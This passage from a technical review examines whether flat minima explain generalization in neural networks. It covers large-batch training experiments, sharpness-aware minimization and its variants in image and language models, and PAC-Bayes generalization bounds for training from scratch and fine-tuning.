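When the training loss is close to zero, dividing these values by 100 gives roughly the rise in loss. For C4, the worst small perturbation raises the loss by about 0.13 at the small-batch solution and by about 4.2 at the large-batch one. Guessing uniformly among 100 classes gives a loss of 4.6, so changing each weight by about a thousandth can make the large-batch network's loss nearly as high as that of guessing.

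In all six networks, the larger batch gave higher sharpness and lower test accuracy. But the size of the increase in sharpness was a poor guide to the size of the accuracy drop. Sharpness rose 167-fold in F1, which lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, and ninefold in C3, which lost 3.1. This mismatch is partly because F1 was trained on MNIST, which is easy. F1 made 11% more errors with large batches, not far from the 14% increase for C4. Kendall's tau between the sharpness ratio and the accuracy drop is −0.2 if the drop is measured in percentage points and +0.2 if it is measured as the proportional increase in errors. Six networks are too few for either value to be good evidence of a relationship.

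Keskar and colleagues ran the search for the worst perturbation for only 10 steps, so they repeated it in random 100-dimensional subspaces. Large-batch solutions were again sharper in every network, usually by a factor of 10 or more. The loss rose steeply in only a few directions, about 5% of the space in their example, and was fairly flat in most others.

A more serious concern is the "+ 1" in the limit on each weight. With ε = 0.001, a weight of 0.01 can change by about 10%, but a weight of 10 can change by only 0.11%. Networks with small weights may therefore look sharper, which is a practical case of the rescaling objection. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) reports that, without weight decay, weights keep growing during training. Over a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training set), their size also changes more with small batches, mainly because they allow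 more updates. If the same happened in the 2016 networks, part of the difference in sharpness reflects the size of the weights.

### Noise and sharp basins

Keskar and colleagues attributed their results to the noise in small-batch gradients. The gradient on a batch estimates the gradient on the whole training set, and its random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the batch size. Going from 256 examples to 5,000 makes the error about 4.4 times smaller. A noisy step can throw the weights out of a sharp, narrow basin but leave them inside a flat, wide one. Small-batch training should therefore keep leaving sharp basins until it reaches a flat one, while large-batch training stays in the first basin it enters.

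They offered several kinds of evidence. One was a plot of the loss along the straight line through a small-batch and a large-batch solution,

w(α) = α w_large + (1 − α) w_small

for α from −1 to 2. The loss rose much more steeply around the large-batch solution at α = 1 than around the small-batch solution at α = 0, and a curved path between them gave a similar picture. These plots don't correct for the size of the weights either.

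Small-batch training also ended 3 to 10 times farther from the initial weights than large-batch training did. Early in training, when the loss was still high, the two methods had similar sharpness. As the loss fell, sharpness rose rapidly in large-batch training, while in small-batch training it stayed level and then declined. These results fit the idea that small-batch training explores first and then settles in a flat basin, but the greater distance could also come from making more updates.

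When Keskar and colleagues varied the batch size more finely, test accuracy fell sharply above about 500 examples for C1 and about 15,000 for F2. They interpreted these thresholds as the points where gradient noise becomes too weak to push the weights out of a sharp basin. However, sharpness was already rising more slowly around the thresholds. If sharpness alone determined accuracy, one would expect accuracy to fall fastest where sharpness rose fastest.

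More recent work supports the claim that noise lowers sharpness, but the effect it found is smaller. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a fully connected network levelled off at about 191 with batches of 50 and about 207 with batches of 1,000. In a convolutional network, the eigenvalue was about 35% lower with batches of 50 than with noiseless gradient descent. In these experiments, the noise holds down the curvature during training, which doesn't require the weights to jump from one basin to another.

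### Starting from small-batch weights

In the experiment most relevant to fine-tuning, Keskar and colleagues varied the starting point of large-batch training. They trained a network with batches of 256 for 100 epochs and saved the weights after each epoch. They then ran large-batch training for 100 epochs from each of the 100 saved sets of weights.

When large-batch training started after only a few epochs of small-batch training, it ended at sharp minima and was no more accurate than large-batch training alone. After enough small-batch epochs, it ended at flatter minima with good test accuracy. Keskar and colleagues inferred that small-batch training had by then found a flat basin, and that large-batch training converged within it.

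This was early evidence that the starting point matters, because the data, optimizer and batch size were the same in all 100 large-batch runs. The experiment is only a partial model of fine-tuning, since the earlier training used the same examples and pre-training usually uses different ones. The later starting points had also received more training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network needed a flat basin or just more updates. On CIFAR, an epoch has about 195 updates with batches of 256 and only 10 with batches of 5,000, so fifty small-batch epochs add nearly 9,800 updates to the 1,000 in the large-batch run.

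### High accuracy at sharp minima

If sharpness causes the accuracy drop, a remedy that eliminates the drop should also eliminate most of the extra sharpness. Keskar and colleagues tried several remedies in their appendix, and the results don't fit this prediction well.

The first remedy Keskar and colleagues tried was data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. For both batch sizes, they flipped the images, rotated them by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to a fifth of their size.

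| Network | Accuracy, small batch with augmentation | Accuracy, large batch with augmentation | Large-batch sharpness without augmentation | Large-batch sharpness with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 83.63% | 82.50% | 707 | 232 |
| C2 | 89.82% | 90.26% | 925 | 469 |
| C3 | 54.55% | 53.03% | 259 | 104 |
| C4 | 63.05% | 65.88% | 422 | 271 |

Large-batch training came within 1.6 points of small-batch accuracy on C1 and C3 and exceeded it on C2 and C4. Sharpness also fell, so flatter minima could have caused the improvement, but C4 had the smallest proportional fall in sharpness and the largest gain in accuracy, 8 points. The large-batch C4 network still had a sharpness of 271, about 21 times that of the original small-batch network, but it was more accurate.

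The second remedy, conservative training, takes three optimizer steps on each batch, with a penalty for moving far from the weights at the start of that batch. On C4, it recovered about nine-tenths of the lost accuracy, while sharpness fell only from 422 to 355. On F2, accuracy rose from 59.45% to 61.94% even though sharpness tripled, from 311 to 928. Accuracy fell slightly on C3. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, improved neither accuracy nor sharpness.

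Keskar and colleagues considered these remedies incomplete because the minima were still sharp. The results matter more to the flat-minima hypothesis as evidence that a large-batch network can be sharp and still generalize as well as a small-batch one. Sharpness may still contribute to the drop in generalization when no remedy is used.

### Too few updates

In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) offered the leading rival explanation, attributing the problem to the number of updates rather than the batch size. For a fixed number of epochs, a batch 32 times larger gives 1/32 as many updates. They found that the distance of the weights from their starting point grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so doubling the distance requires squaring the number of updates. Large-batch training may therefore end before the weights have moved far enough.

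They tested this on six image classifiers, including F1, C1 and C3 from the 2016 experiments, using SGD with momentum and mostly comparing batches of 4,096 and 128. They introduced three changes in turn:

- The learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size, which keeps the noise in each update about the same.
- Batch normalization, a rescaling of each layer's signals by their average and spread over the batch, uses small groups of 128 examples instead of the full batch.
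- Training continues until the large-batch network has made as many updates as the small-batch one.

For C3, small batches gave 61.25% validation accuracy and large batches 51.50%. The higher learning rate raised the large-batch accuracy to 57.38%, the new normalization to 57.5%, and the extra updates to 63.20%. With all three changes, large-batch training beat small-batch training on five networks and fell 0.13 points short on the sixth.

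This is strong evidence that large-batch training doesn't have to generalize worse, but weaker evidence that the number of updates alone explains the difference, because on C3 the learning rate mattered about as much as the extra updates. The learning rate also affects sharpness directly. The extra updates took much more computation too, since each one used 32 times as many examples as a small-batch update.

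The 2016 networks had trained until their loss stopped improving, but that doesn't prove they had received enough updates. Hoffer and colleagues found that continuing at a high learning rate improved the final accuracy even when the validation error had levelled off. The benefit appeared after they lowered the learning rate. The extra steps in conservative training may have helped for the same reason.

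None of this refutes the flat-minima hypothesis. Hoffer and colleagues assumed that flat minima matter and argued that reaching one takes many updates. They disagreed with the 2016 explanation mainly about why large-batch training fails to reach them.

A recent replication leaves the same ambiguity. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. With batches of 8,192, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 613 and the generalization gap, measured in loss, was 0.399. With batches of 32, they were 94 and 0.229. A second network showed the same pattern. But batch sizes were compared at a fixed number of epochs, so the large-batch networks received far fewer updates. Sharpness and the gap were uncorrelated across 20 ResNet-20 runs that differed only in their random seed, but these runs were so similar that only a strong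 correlation would have been easy to detect.

### Language-model pre-training

Language model pre-training is a different test because it often uses each text only once or a few times, so the model has less opportunity to memorize it. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of 170 million weights for 20,480 updates each, with batches of 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens (pieces of text). Smaller batches again gave wider basins, but larger batches gave lower validation loss, so the flatter models did worse.

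Training every model for the same number of updates favours large batches, because they process more data. The largest-batch model processed about 160 billion tokens and the smallest-batch model about 10 billion. Training for equal epochs has the opposite bias. For a given number of tokens, small-batch training reduced the loss faster. The reversal therefore shows that the sign of the correlation can depend on what the experimenter holds fixed, not that sharpness is beneficial.

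Zhou and colleagues explain the result as a trade-off between depth and width. In their simplified theory, training is most likely to end in the basin with the lowest value of

F = L + (τ/2) log det H

where L is the loss at the bottom of the basin and log det H is the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The noise level τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose a sharp basin has L = 2.90 and log det H = 10, while a flat one has L = 3.00 and log det H = 0. At τ = 0.01, the sharp basin has the lower F (2.95 against 3.00). At τ = 0.04, the flat one does (3.00 against 3.10). Larger batches reduce τ and so favour the deeper basin, even if it is sharper.

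The theory assumes extremely small steps and a convenient form of noise, but one of its predictions matched experiments well. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, and dividing the learning rate by 4 while multiplying the batch size by 4 all produced nearly the same loss curve, while only dividing the learning rate by 4 produced a different one.

Starting with small batches and enlarging them later also works well here, as the 2016 experiment with saved weights would suggest. Zhou and colleagues nearly matched the loss of a fixed 7.8-million-token batch with about a quarter of the tokens. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), a similar schedule took 43% fewer updates than using small batches throughout and gave slightly lower loss. Using large batches throughout gave the highest loss. Both results concern training efficiency, and neither depends on flat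 minima generalizing better.

Whether small batches help generalization may depend on how often the model trains on the same data. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, found that small batches had only computational benefits, and did not improve generalization, in image and language models trained on each example only once. When language models train repeatedly on the same text, very large batches again do worse. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), the best batch size was consistently near 64 for models of 153 million to 1.5 billion weights, and the smallest batches were not always the best.

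## What does sharpness-aware minimization show?

Keskar and colleagues changed the batch size and found that sharpness and test accuracy changed together. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a more direct test because it is designed to lower sharpness itself. It reduces test error in image classifiers whether they start from random or pre-trained weights, and it usually finds flatter minima. It is much less clear whether the flatness causes the improvement.

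### One update, step by step

SAM replaces the training loss with the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

minimize over w: max L(w + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Searching thoroughly for the worst ε at every step would cost too much. Foret and colleagues therefore use the straight-line approximation L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + g·ε, where g is the gradient at w. For a fixed length, g·ε is largest when ε points along g, so the approximate worst perturbation is

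ε̂ = ρ g / ‖g‖

Because ε̂ depends on w, the gradient of L(w + ε̂) has two terms:

∇L(w + ε̂) + (dε̂/dw)ᵀ ∇L(w + ε̂)

The second term contains second derivatives of the loss, and SAM drops it. With learning rate η, the update is

w ← w − η ∇L(w + ε̂)

Each update computes one gradient at w to find ε̂ and another at w + ε̂, so it takes about twice as much computation as an SGD update.

The two-weight loss L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has a sharp minimum at (10, 0.1) and a flat one at (1, 1). The table shows one update near each minimum, with ρ = 0.05 and η = 0.01.

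| | Near the sharp minimum | Near the flat minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | (10, 0.11) | (1, 1.1) |
| Starting loss | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Gradient g | (0.011, 1.0) | (0.11, 0.10) |
| Perturbation ε̂ | (0.0006, 0.050) | (0.037, 0.034) |
| Gradient at w + ε̂ | (0.096, 6.0) | (0.20, 0.18) |
| Weights after the update | (9.999, 0.050) | (0.998, 1.098) |
| Loss after the update | 0.125 | 0.0046 |

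From the sharp starting point, plain gradient descent would move to about (10, 0.10) and stay there. SAM takes its gradient from higher up the steep wall, where the gradient is six times as large, so it overshoots to the other side of the valley. With further updates, w₂ bounces between about 0.05 and 0.15 while w₁ falls by about 0.002 every second update, so the weights drift towards flatter minima. Near the flat minimum, SAM's gradient is less than twice as large as the ordinary one, and the loss keeps falling.

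SAM's two shortcuts do little or no harm to test accuracy. When Foret and colleagues kept the second-derivative term, test error on CIFAR-10 went up. Searching for the worst perturbation in five steps instead of one left CIFAR-10 error at 2.77% and lowered CIFAR-100 error only from 16.72% to 16.60%.

Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, point out that SAM computes a gradient at nearby weights and applies it at the original weights. In their plots, this gradient points closer to the highest nearby loss than the gradient at the original weights does. After several search steps, the path may have curved away, which makes the last gradient less accurate when applied at the original weights. Their variant estimates the direction of the highest loss explicitly, and it generalized better than SAM. This is some evidence that lowering the worst nearby loss does matter.

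### Results in both regimes

Foret and colleagues compared SAM with ordinary training on many image datasets. The from-scratch results below come from 200 epochs of training, with basic data augmentation on CIFAR-100. The fine-tuned network, EfficientNet-b7, was pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Regime | Network and data | Test error without SAM | Test error with SAM |
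|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| From scratch | ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| Fine-tuning | EfficientNet-b7, Stanford Cars | 5.94% | 5.18% |
| Fine-tuning | EfficientNet-b7, CIFAR-100 | 7.68% | 7.44% |

Extra computation doesn't explain SAM's gains in models trained from scratch. On CIFAR, Foret and colleagues also trained the models without SAM for twice as many epochs, and reported the better of their results at the two lengths. On ImageNet, 100 epochs with SAM took about as much computation as 200 without it, but ResNet-152 reached 19.2% error with SAM and 20.3% without.

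SAM reduced EfficientNet-b7's error on all nine fine-tuning datasets. The median relative reduction was about 6%, versus about 12% across the fifteen from-scratch comparisons on CIFAR-100. These figures are only roughly comparable because the networks and most of the datasets differ.

SAM improved accuracy most when the training data was corrupted. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were random, a small network reached 68.8% accuracy on clean test images with SGD and 93.4% with SAM. SAM evidently makes wrong labels harder to memorize, though not necessarily by finding flat minima.

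Foret and colleagues checked that SAM lowers sharpness by computing the Hessian of a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization. The largest eigenvalue was about 24 with ordinary training and about 1 with SAM. This network was trained from scratch, so the measurement doesn't show that the fine-tuned networks also became flatter.

To test whether m-sharpness tracks the generalization gap better when m is small, they used models from a public competition on predicting generalization. The mutual information between the two quantities, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other, was higher for smaller m. SAM also gave lower test error when it used smaller groups.

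These results are good evidence that a method designed to lower sharpness helps both when training from scratch and when fine-tuning. They don't show that we can use sharpness to rank models that differ in other ways. SAM also changes a network's gradients, features and confidence, any of which could explain the gain.

### Flatter networks with higher test error

In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) found that a flatter network can generalize worse. They trained image classifiers to zero training error with the same weight decay, using SAM or SGD and a batch size of 128 or 1,024. The large-batch SAM network was flatter than the small-batch SGD network but had higher test error, at 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100. Sharpness did not rank all the networks correctly at any perturbation radius they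 tried. At a given batch size, however, the SAM network was both flatter and more accurate than the SGD network, so sharpness tracked the effect of SAM but not the effect of batch size.

The two can also separate when only SAM's radius changes. Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100 with different radii, batch sizes and learning rates. They derived an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue of any minimum where SAM can settle, under assumptions that hold only close to the minimum:

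λₘₐₓ ≤ (bΓ / 2ρη²)^(1/3)

Here b is the batch size and Γ bounds the average length of the gradient. Doubling ρ lowers the limit by about 21%. In the experiments, larger radii generally gave smaller eigenvalues, as predicted, but when the radius was too large, further flattening could come with lower test accuracy.

Nor does SAM lower every measure of sharpness, as Mason-Williams and colleagues found.

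### Small groups and batch noise

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that SAM helped substantially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 only when it computed each perturbation from a small group of examples, here 128. Random perturbations and perturbations computed from the whole training set barely helped. If SAM worked by flattening the training loss, perturbations computed from the whole training set should have worked too.

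They ruled out two simple reasons for the advantage of small groups. One is that the worst perturbation is easier to find for a small group, but searching in ten steps instead of one did not improve generalization. The other is that small groups change batch normalization, but the advantage remained in networks that used group normalization, which does not depend on the other examples in the batch. They prefer the explanation that small-group SAM steers training towards a better solution among the many that fit the data, which they proved for a simple linear model.

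A short calculation shows how group size changes what SAM penalizes. To first order, SAM adds ρ times the length of each group's gradient to the loss. For random groups of m examples, the average squared length is about

‖g‖² + V/m

where g is the gradient on the whole training set and V is the total variance of the individual examples' gradients. Suppose that ‖g‖ = 0.01 and V = 1. The typical gradient length is then about 0.09 for groups of 128 but only 0.01 for the whole training set. Small-group SAM therefore mostly penalizes disagreement between examples, which full-set SAM ignores.

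*Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) tests this more directly by splitting SAM's perturbation into the full gradient and the noise specific to the current batch. Replacing the noise with that of another batch made generalization worse, while using only the current batch's noise worked better than ordinary SAM. So the perturbation seems to help by raising the loss on the current batch in particular, rather than the training loss as a whole.

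This does not necessarily rule out flatness. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025) derives approximate equations for SAM's training path in which batch noise pushes training towards lower sharpness. On this account, small groups help because they strengthen this effect. Small groups also take longer to process, because a computer has to handle the groups within a batch one after another.

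A related criticism is that SAM mainly shortens gradients and has little effect on curvature. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes to correct this by fixing the rise in loss, σ, and setting the radius to about σ/‖g‖. This method, LE-SAM, raised the CIFAR-100 accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to 81.51%, compared with 80.17% for SAM and 78.31% for SGD. It also gave a smaller top Hessian eigenvalue and a smaller Hessian trace than either SAM or SGD, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts.

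Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to removing the penalty on gradient length. This explanation is doubtful because SAM and LE-SAM both add approximately ρHg/‖g‖ to the ordinary gradient, and subtracting this term shortens the gradient. LE-SAM only changes the term's strength, making it stronger when gradients are short.

### Different features

SAM also changes the internal features a network uses. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, measured how many independent directions account for 99% of the variation in a layer's outputs. In the middle of one image transformer trained on ImageNet, the number was 412 with ordinary training and 346 with SAM. They found the same effect when they fine-tuned pre-trained image and language models together on captioned photographs. In a simple two-layer network, SAM caused the effect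 by switching off many of the hidden units.

Two results suggest that low-rank features are a side effect of SAM, and that their simplicity does not explain why SAM improves generalization. As ρ grew, the rank kept falling while test error fell and then rose. Forcing the features to have low rank without using SAM also did not improve generalization.

Feature quality is a more promising explanation. In the same experiments, features from the middle of SAM-trained networks were better at classifying images from a dataset the network had not been trained on. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) attributes SAM's benefit to more balanced learning, in which a network relies less exclusively on the easiest features to learn. This would fit the transfer results and doesn't require a flat minimum.

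### The last few epochs

The timing of SAM's effect is more favorable to the flat-minima hypothesis. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, trained image classifiers with SGD and switched to SAM near the end. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, using SAM for only the last one to five of 200 epochs gave nearly the same test error as using it throughout. The largest Hessian eigenvalue dropped just as abruptly. Networks trained with SAM for the first 80% of training and SGD for the rest were much less accurate and sharper than networks trained only with SAM.

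They explain this through stability. Let B be the batch size, γ a measure of how closely gradient noise follows the curvature, and ‖H‖ the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Under their assumptions, SGD can settle only at a minimum where

‖H‖² ≤ B / (η²γ)

and SAM only where

‖H‖² (1 + ρ²γ‖H‖²/B) ≤ B / (η²γ)

SGD tends to end close to its sharpness limit, which is higher than SAM's. After the switch to SAM, the weights therefore leave the minimum quickly, as they did in the two-weight example, and settle at a flatter point in the same valley. Zhou and colleagues found no barrier of high loss between the two solutions.

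Sharpness and test error fall together within a few epochs late in training, so any other cause of the improvement must also take effect that late and that quickly. Features that take most of training to develop are an unlikely cause, but small-group noise remains possible. The experiment resembles fine-tuning in that SAM starts from trained weights, but the data stay the same.

### Why SAM fails in language modelling

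In language-model pre-training, SAM lowers sharpness without improving the model. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, trained transformers of up to 1.2 billion weights to predict the next token of web text. SAM usually did slightly worse than AdamW, the standard optimizer for such models, despite using twice the computation per step. The best radius for SAM appeared to be zero, which is the same as not using SAM.

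They traced the failure to the confidence problem that logit normalization is meant to correct. The Hessian is the sum of two parts. One reflects how the loss curves as the logits change, and the other how the network's outputs curve as the weights change. With two classes, the first part contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, even if the confident prediction is wrong. SAM can therefore lower sharpness just by making the model more confident.

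In image transformers, the two parts contributed about equally to SAM's push towards flatness for most of training. In language models, the confidence part dominated almost from the start. Singh and colleagues then built Functional-SAM, which removes most of the confidence part by perturbing the weights only when it computes how the outputs respond to them. They also tried preconditioning, which scales the perturbation of each weight in the way AdamW scales its updates. These are the results for a model of 24 million weights:

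| Method | Validation loss | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.6 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

The largest eigenvalue was by far the lowest for SAM, which also had the highest loss. Across the four models, Kendall's tau between sharpness and validation loss is −0.33 for the largest eigenvalue and 0.67 for the trace. Four models are too few to establish either correlation, but the sign here depends on the measure.

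Functional-SAM still beat AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, with a validation loss of 2.61 against 2.63. Singh and colleagues take such gains as evidence that the right kind of flatness helps language models too. But they compared the methods at equal numbers of steps, so Functional-SAM used about twice as much computation. Also, no model saw the same batch of text twice, so the lower loss may reflect faster learning more than a smaller generalization gap.

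### SAM variants in fine-tuning

SAM does better in fine-tuning language models. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (2021) reports gains on language tasks that were often larger when labelled data were scarce. Singh and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning is an exception because the weights move only a short distance. Another possible reason is that small labelled datasets are easier to memorize than a stream of new text, so there is more overfitting for SAM to prevent.

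Recent results for images also favour SAM. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pre-trained image transformer on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 88.31% with SGD, 89.34% with SAM and 89.65% with LE-SAM. On CIFAR-10, it was 98.08%, 98.28% and 98.72%.

The out-of-distribution results are less consistent. Each model was trained on one type of image and tested on others, starting from pre-trained weights for the PACS dataset and from random weights for VLCS. SAM raised average accuracy from 54.78% to 55.69% on PACS and from 50.76% to 52.63% on VLCS. But two of the four PACS scores fell slightly, and three of the four VLCS scores fell while the other rose by 8.8 points. LE-SAM had the highest average on both datasets.

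Much current fine-tuning of language models uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which creates a complication for SAM. LoRA freezes a pre-trained weight matrix W₀ and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses W₀ + sBA, where s is a fixed scale. Perturbing both small matrices changes their product to

(B + E_B)(A + E_A) = BA + E_B A + B E_A + E_B E_A

The two perturbations interfere with each other, and their effect depends on how the scale is divided between A and B. The rescaling problem therefore also occurs inside the adapter.

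*EFlat-LoRA* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the worst perturbation of the full weight matrix and converts it into a change to B alone. The conversion is approximate because A limits how changes to B can alter the full matrix. The method reuses a running average of earlier perturbations to avoid a second gradient computation. With RoBERTa-large on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it beat ordinary LoRA by an average of 1.0 percentage point and full fine-tuning by 0.5 points. It also improved a vision-language model by 1.0 to 1.5 points on two question-answering datasets.

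Deng and colleagues conclude that generalization in LoRA is closely related to sharpness. The accuracy gains alone can't establish this, because batch noise also shapes their perturbations and could improve accuracy for the reasons found in image classifiers.

Other work adapts SAM to particular kinds of fine-tuning. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to reduce the computation SAM needs and includes tests on RoBERTa and a Llama model with 3 billion weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Because this method works with the model's logits, its success would be only indirect evidence about flatness in the weights.

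## Is there a proof that flat minima generalize?

No theorem shows that flat minima generalize in every network. Existing proofs show only that a network's test loss can't be much higher than its training loss if the network tolerates noise in its weights, which is a form of flatness, and those weights also lie close to a point chosen before training. In some networks small enough to analyse completely, even the flattest minimum can generalize badly.

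### Noise and distance

The main tool is the PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s. It requires a starting point for the weights, fixed before anyone looks at the training examples. The network can then train in any way at all. Let D be the distance from the starting point to the trained weights w, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, the version that Foret and colleagues use becomes

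average test loss ≤ average training loss + √[(D²/2σ² + log(n/p)) / 2(n − 1)]

Both averages are over the noise. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − p over the random choice of the n training examples.

The first term on the right is the average training loss of the noisy weights. It equals the training loss at w plus the average-case sharpness at radius σ, so a flat minimum keeps it low.

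Without the logarithm, which is usually small, the penalty is about √(D²/4σ²n). With n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and σ = 0.01, the penalty is about 2.24 at a distance of 10 and 0.11 at a distance of 0.5. These distances are illustrative, not measured. A penalty of 2.24 makes the bound useless, because the loss can't exceed 1. With a penalty of 0.11, if a network's noisy copies average 5% training error, they average at most about 16% test error.

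This is why pre-training can change what a bound guarantees. Training from scratch usually has to move the weights far from any point chosen in advance. In fine-tuning, the pre-trained weights can serve as the starting point, and the fine-tuned weights may end up close to them. The same theorem applies in both cases, but it is more likely to be informative in fine-tuning. However, pre-training must not have used the fine-tuning examples, because the starting point would then depend on them.

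More noise lowers the penalty but raises the sharpness term. For small perturbations, average-case sharpness is ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, so one can work out which σ gives the smallest total:

| Distance | Trace | Best σ | Sharpness | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.035 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

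Halving the distance lowers the total by 37%, while halving the trace lowers it by 21%, so this bound is more sensitive to distance than to the same proportional change in sharpness. Strictly, one also has to choose σ in advance, but trying several values from a preset list adds only a little to the logarithm.

### The bound behind SAM

Foret and colleagues used a version of this bound to motivate SAM. For a network with k weights, and leaving out a factor very close to 1 and some smaller terms, it is

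test loss at w ≤ max L(w + ε) + √[(k log(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²) + 4 log(n/p)) / (n − 1)], with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

The starting point is zero, so the distance is the length of w. The highest training loss within radius ρ replaces the average over noise, which is allowed because the noise is scaled so that it is rarely longer than ρ. The left side concerns the trained network instead of its noisy copies. This last change requires assuming that adding noise doesn't lower the test loss. Foret and colleagues expect this to be true of a trained network but not of every setting of the weights.

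The result is far too loose to guarantee anything about a large network. Noise with a total length of 0.05, spread over ten million weights, moves each weight by about 0.000016. Noise this small makes the penalty very large, about 46 if w has length 10 and there are 50,000 training examples. With the same noise length and number of weights, the bound exceeds 1 for any w longer than 0.004.

Foret and colleagues replaced this penalty with ordinary weight decay in training because its exact form depends heavily on details of the proof. The bound motivated SAM's objective, but it doesn't explain SAM's gains in test accuracy, which were found experimentally. The proof also supports average-case sharpness more directly than the worst-case sharpness that SAM targets, since it uses the worst case only as an upper bound on the average.

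### A bound for fine-tuning

Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, derived a much tighter bound by taking the pre-trained weights as the starting point and allowing different amounts of noise in different directions. Apart from constants and an error term that shrinks as n grows, the gap between test and training loss is at most

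Σᵢ √(vᵢᵀHᵢvᵢ / n)

The sum is over layers. The vector vᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made to layer i's weights, and Hᵢ is that layer's Hessian with its negative eigenvalues set to zero. Each layer's term uses whichever single example makes it largest.

The formula comes from the same trade-off as before. Suppose a layer has one weight, which moved by v in a direction with curvature h. Up to constants, noise with variance σ² adds hσ² to the bound for sharpness and v²/(nσ²) for distance. The distance term has no square root because Ju and colleagues use a form of the PAC-Bayes bound that instead multiplies the training loss by slightly more than 1. The sum is smallest when σ² = |v|/√(nh), where it equals 2√(hv²/n). With many weights, the best noise variance is large in flat directions and small in sharp ones.

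This bound therefore depends on curvature only in the directions in which fine-tuning moved the weights. With 50,000 examples, a move of 0.5 along a direction with curvature 4 contributes 0.0045, and the same move along a direction with curvature 400 contributes 0.045. A direction in which the weights did not move contributes nothing, however sharp it is. The trace and the largest eigenvalue don't take into account which directions the weights moved in, so a network can look sharp by either measure and still have a good bound.

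Ju and colleagues computed the bound for fine-tuned models and compared it with six earlier bounds. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, theirs was 2.26, while the earlier ones ranged from about 1.6 million to 2 × 10⁶⁹. On CIFAR-100, theirs was 7.23. For the language model BERT, it was 3.83 on one binary classification task and 9.71 on another.

This is a very large improvement, but the values are still high. Guessing uniformly gives a cross-entropy loss of 2.30 with ten classes, 4.61 with a hundred and 0.69 with two. Only the CIFAR-10 value is below the loss from guessing, and the difference is small.

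The measure is better at tracking differences between models. Ju and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on two image datasets and BERT on a language task, using methods such as early stopping, weight decay and penalties on distance from the pre-trained weights. Models with higher values of the measure tended to have larger gaps between test and training loss. They also fine-tuned an image transformer under ten different limits on how far its weights could move. The measure followed the actual gap closely and was on a similar scale, whereas they had to divide an earlier distance-based bound by 10⁷⁴ to fit it on the same plot.

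These experiments provide limited evidence about flatness because their measure combines curvature with distance. The transformer experiment varied distance deliberately, so distance alone might explain much of the fit. Ju and colleagues also took the largest curvature over the training and test examples together, which is reasonable for checking a theorem but makes the measure less useful for predicting generalization from training data. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, but a standard ResNet uses rectified units, which are not smooth.

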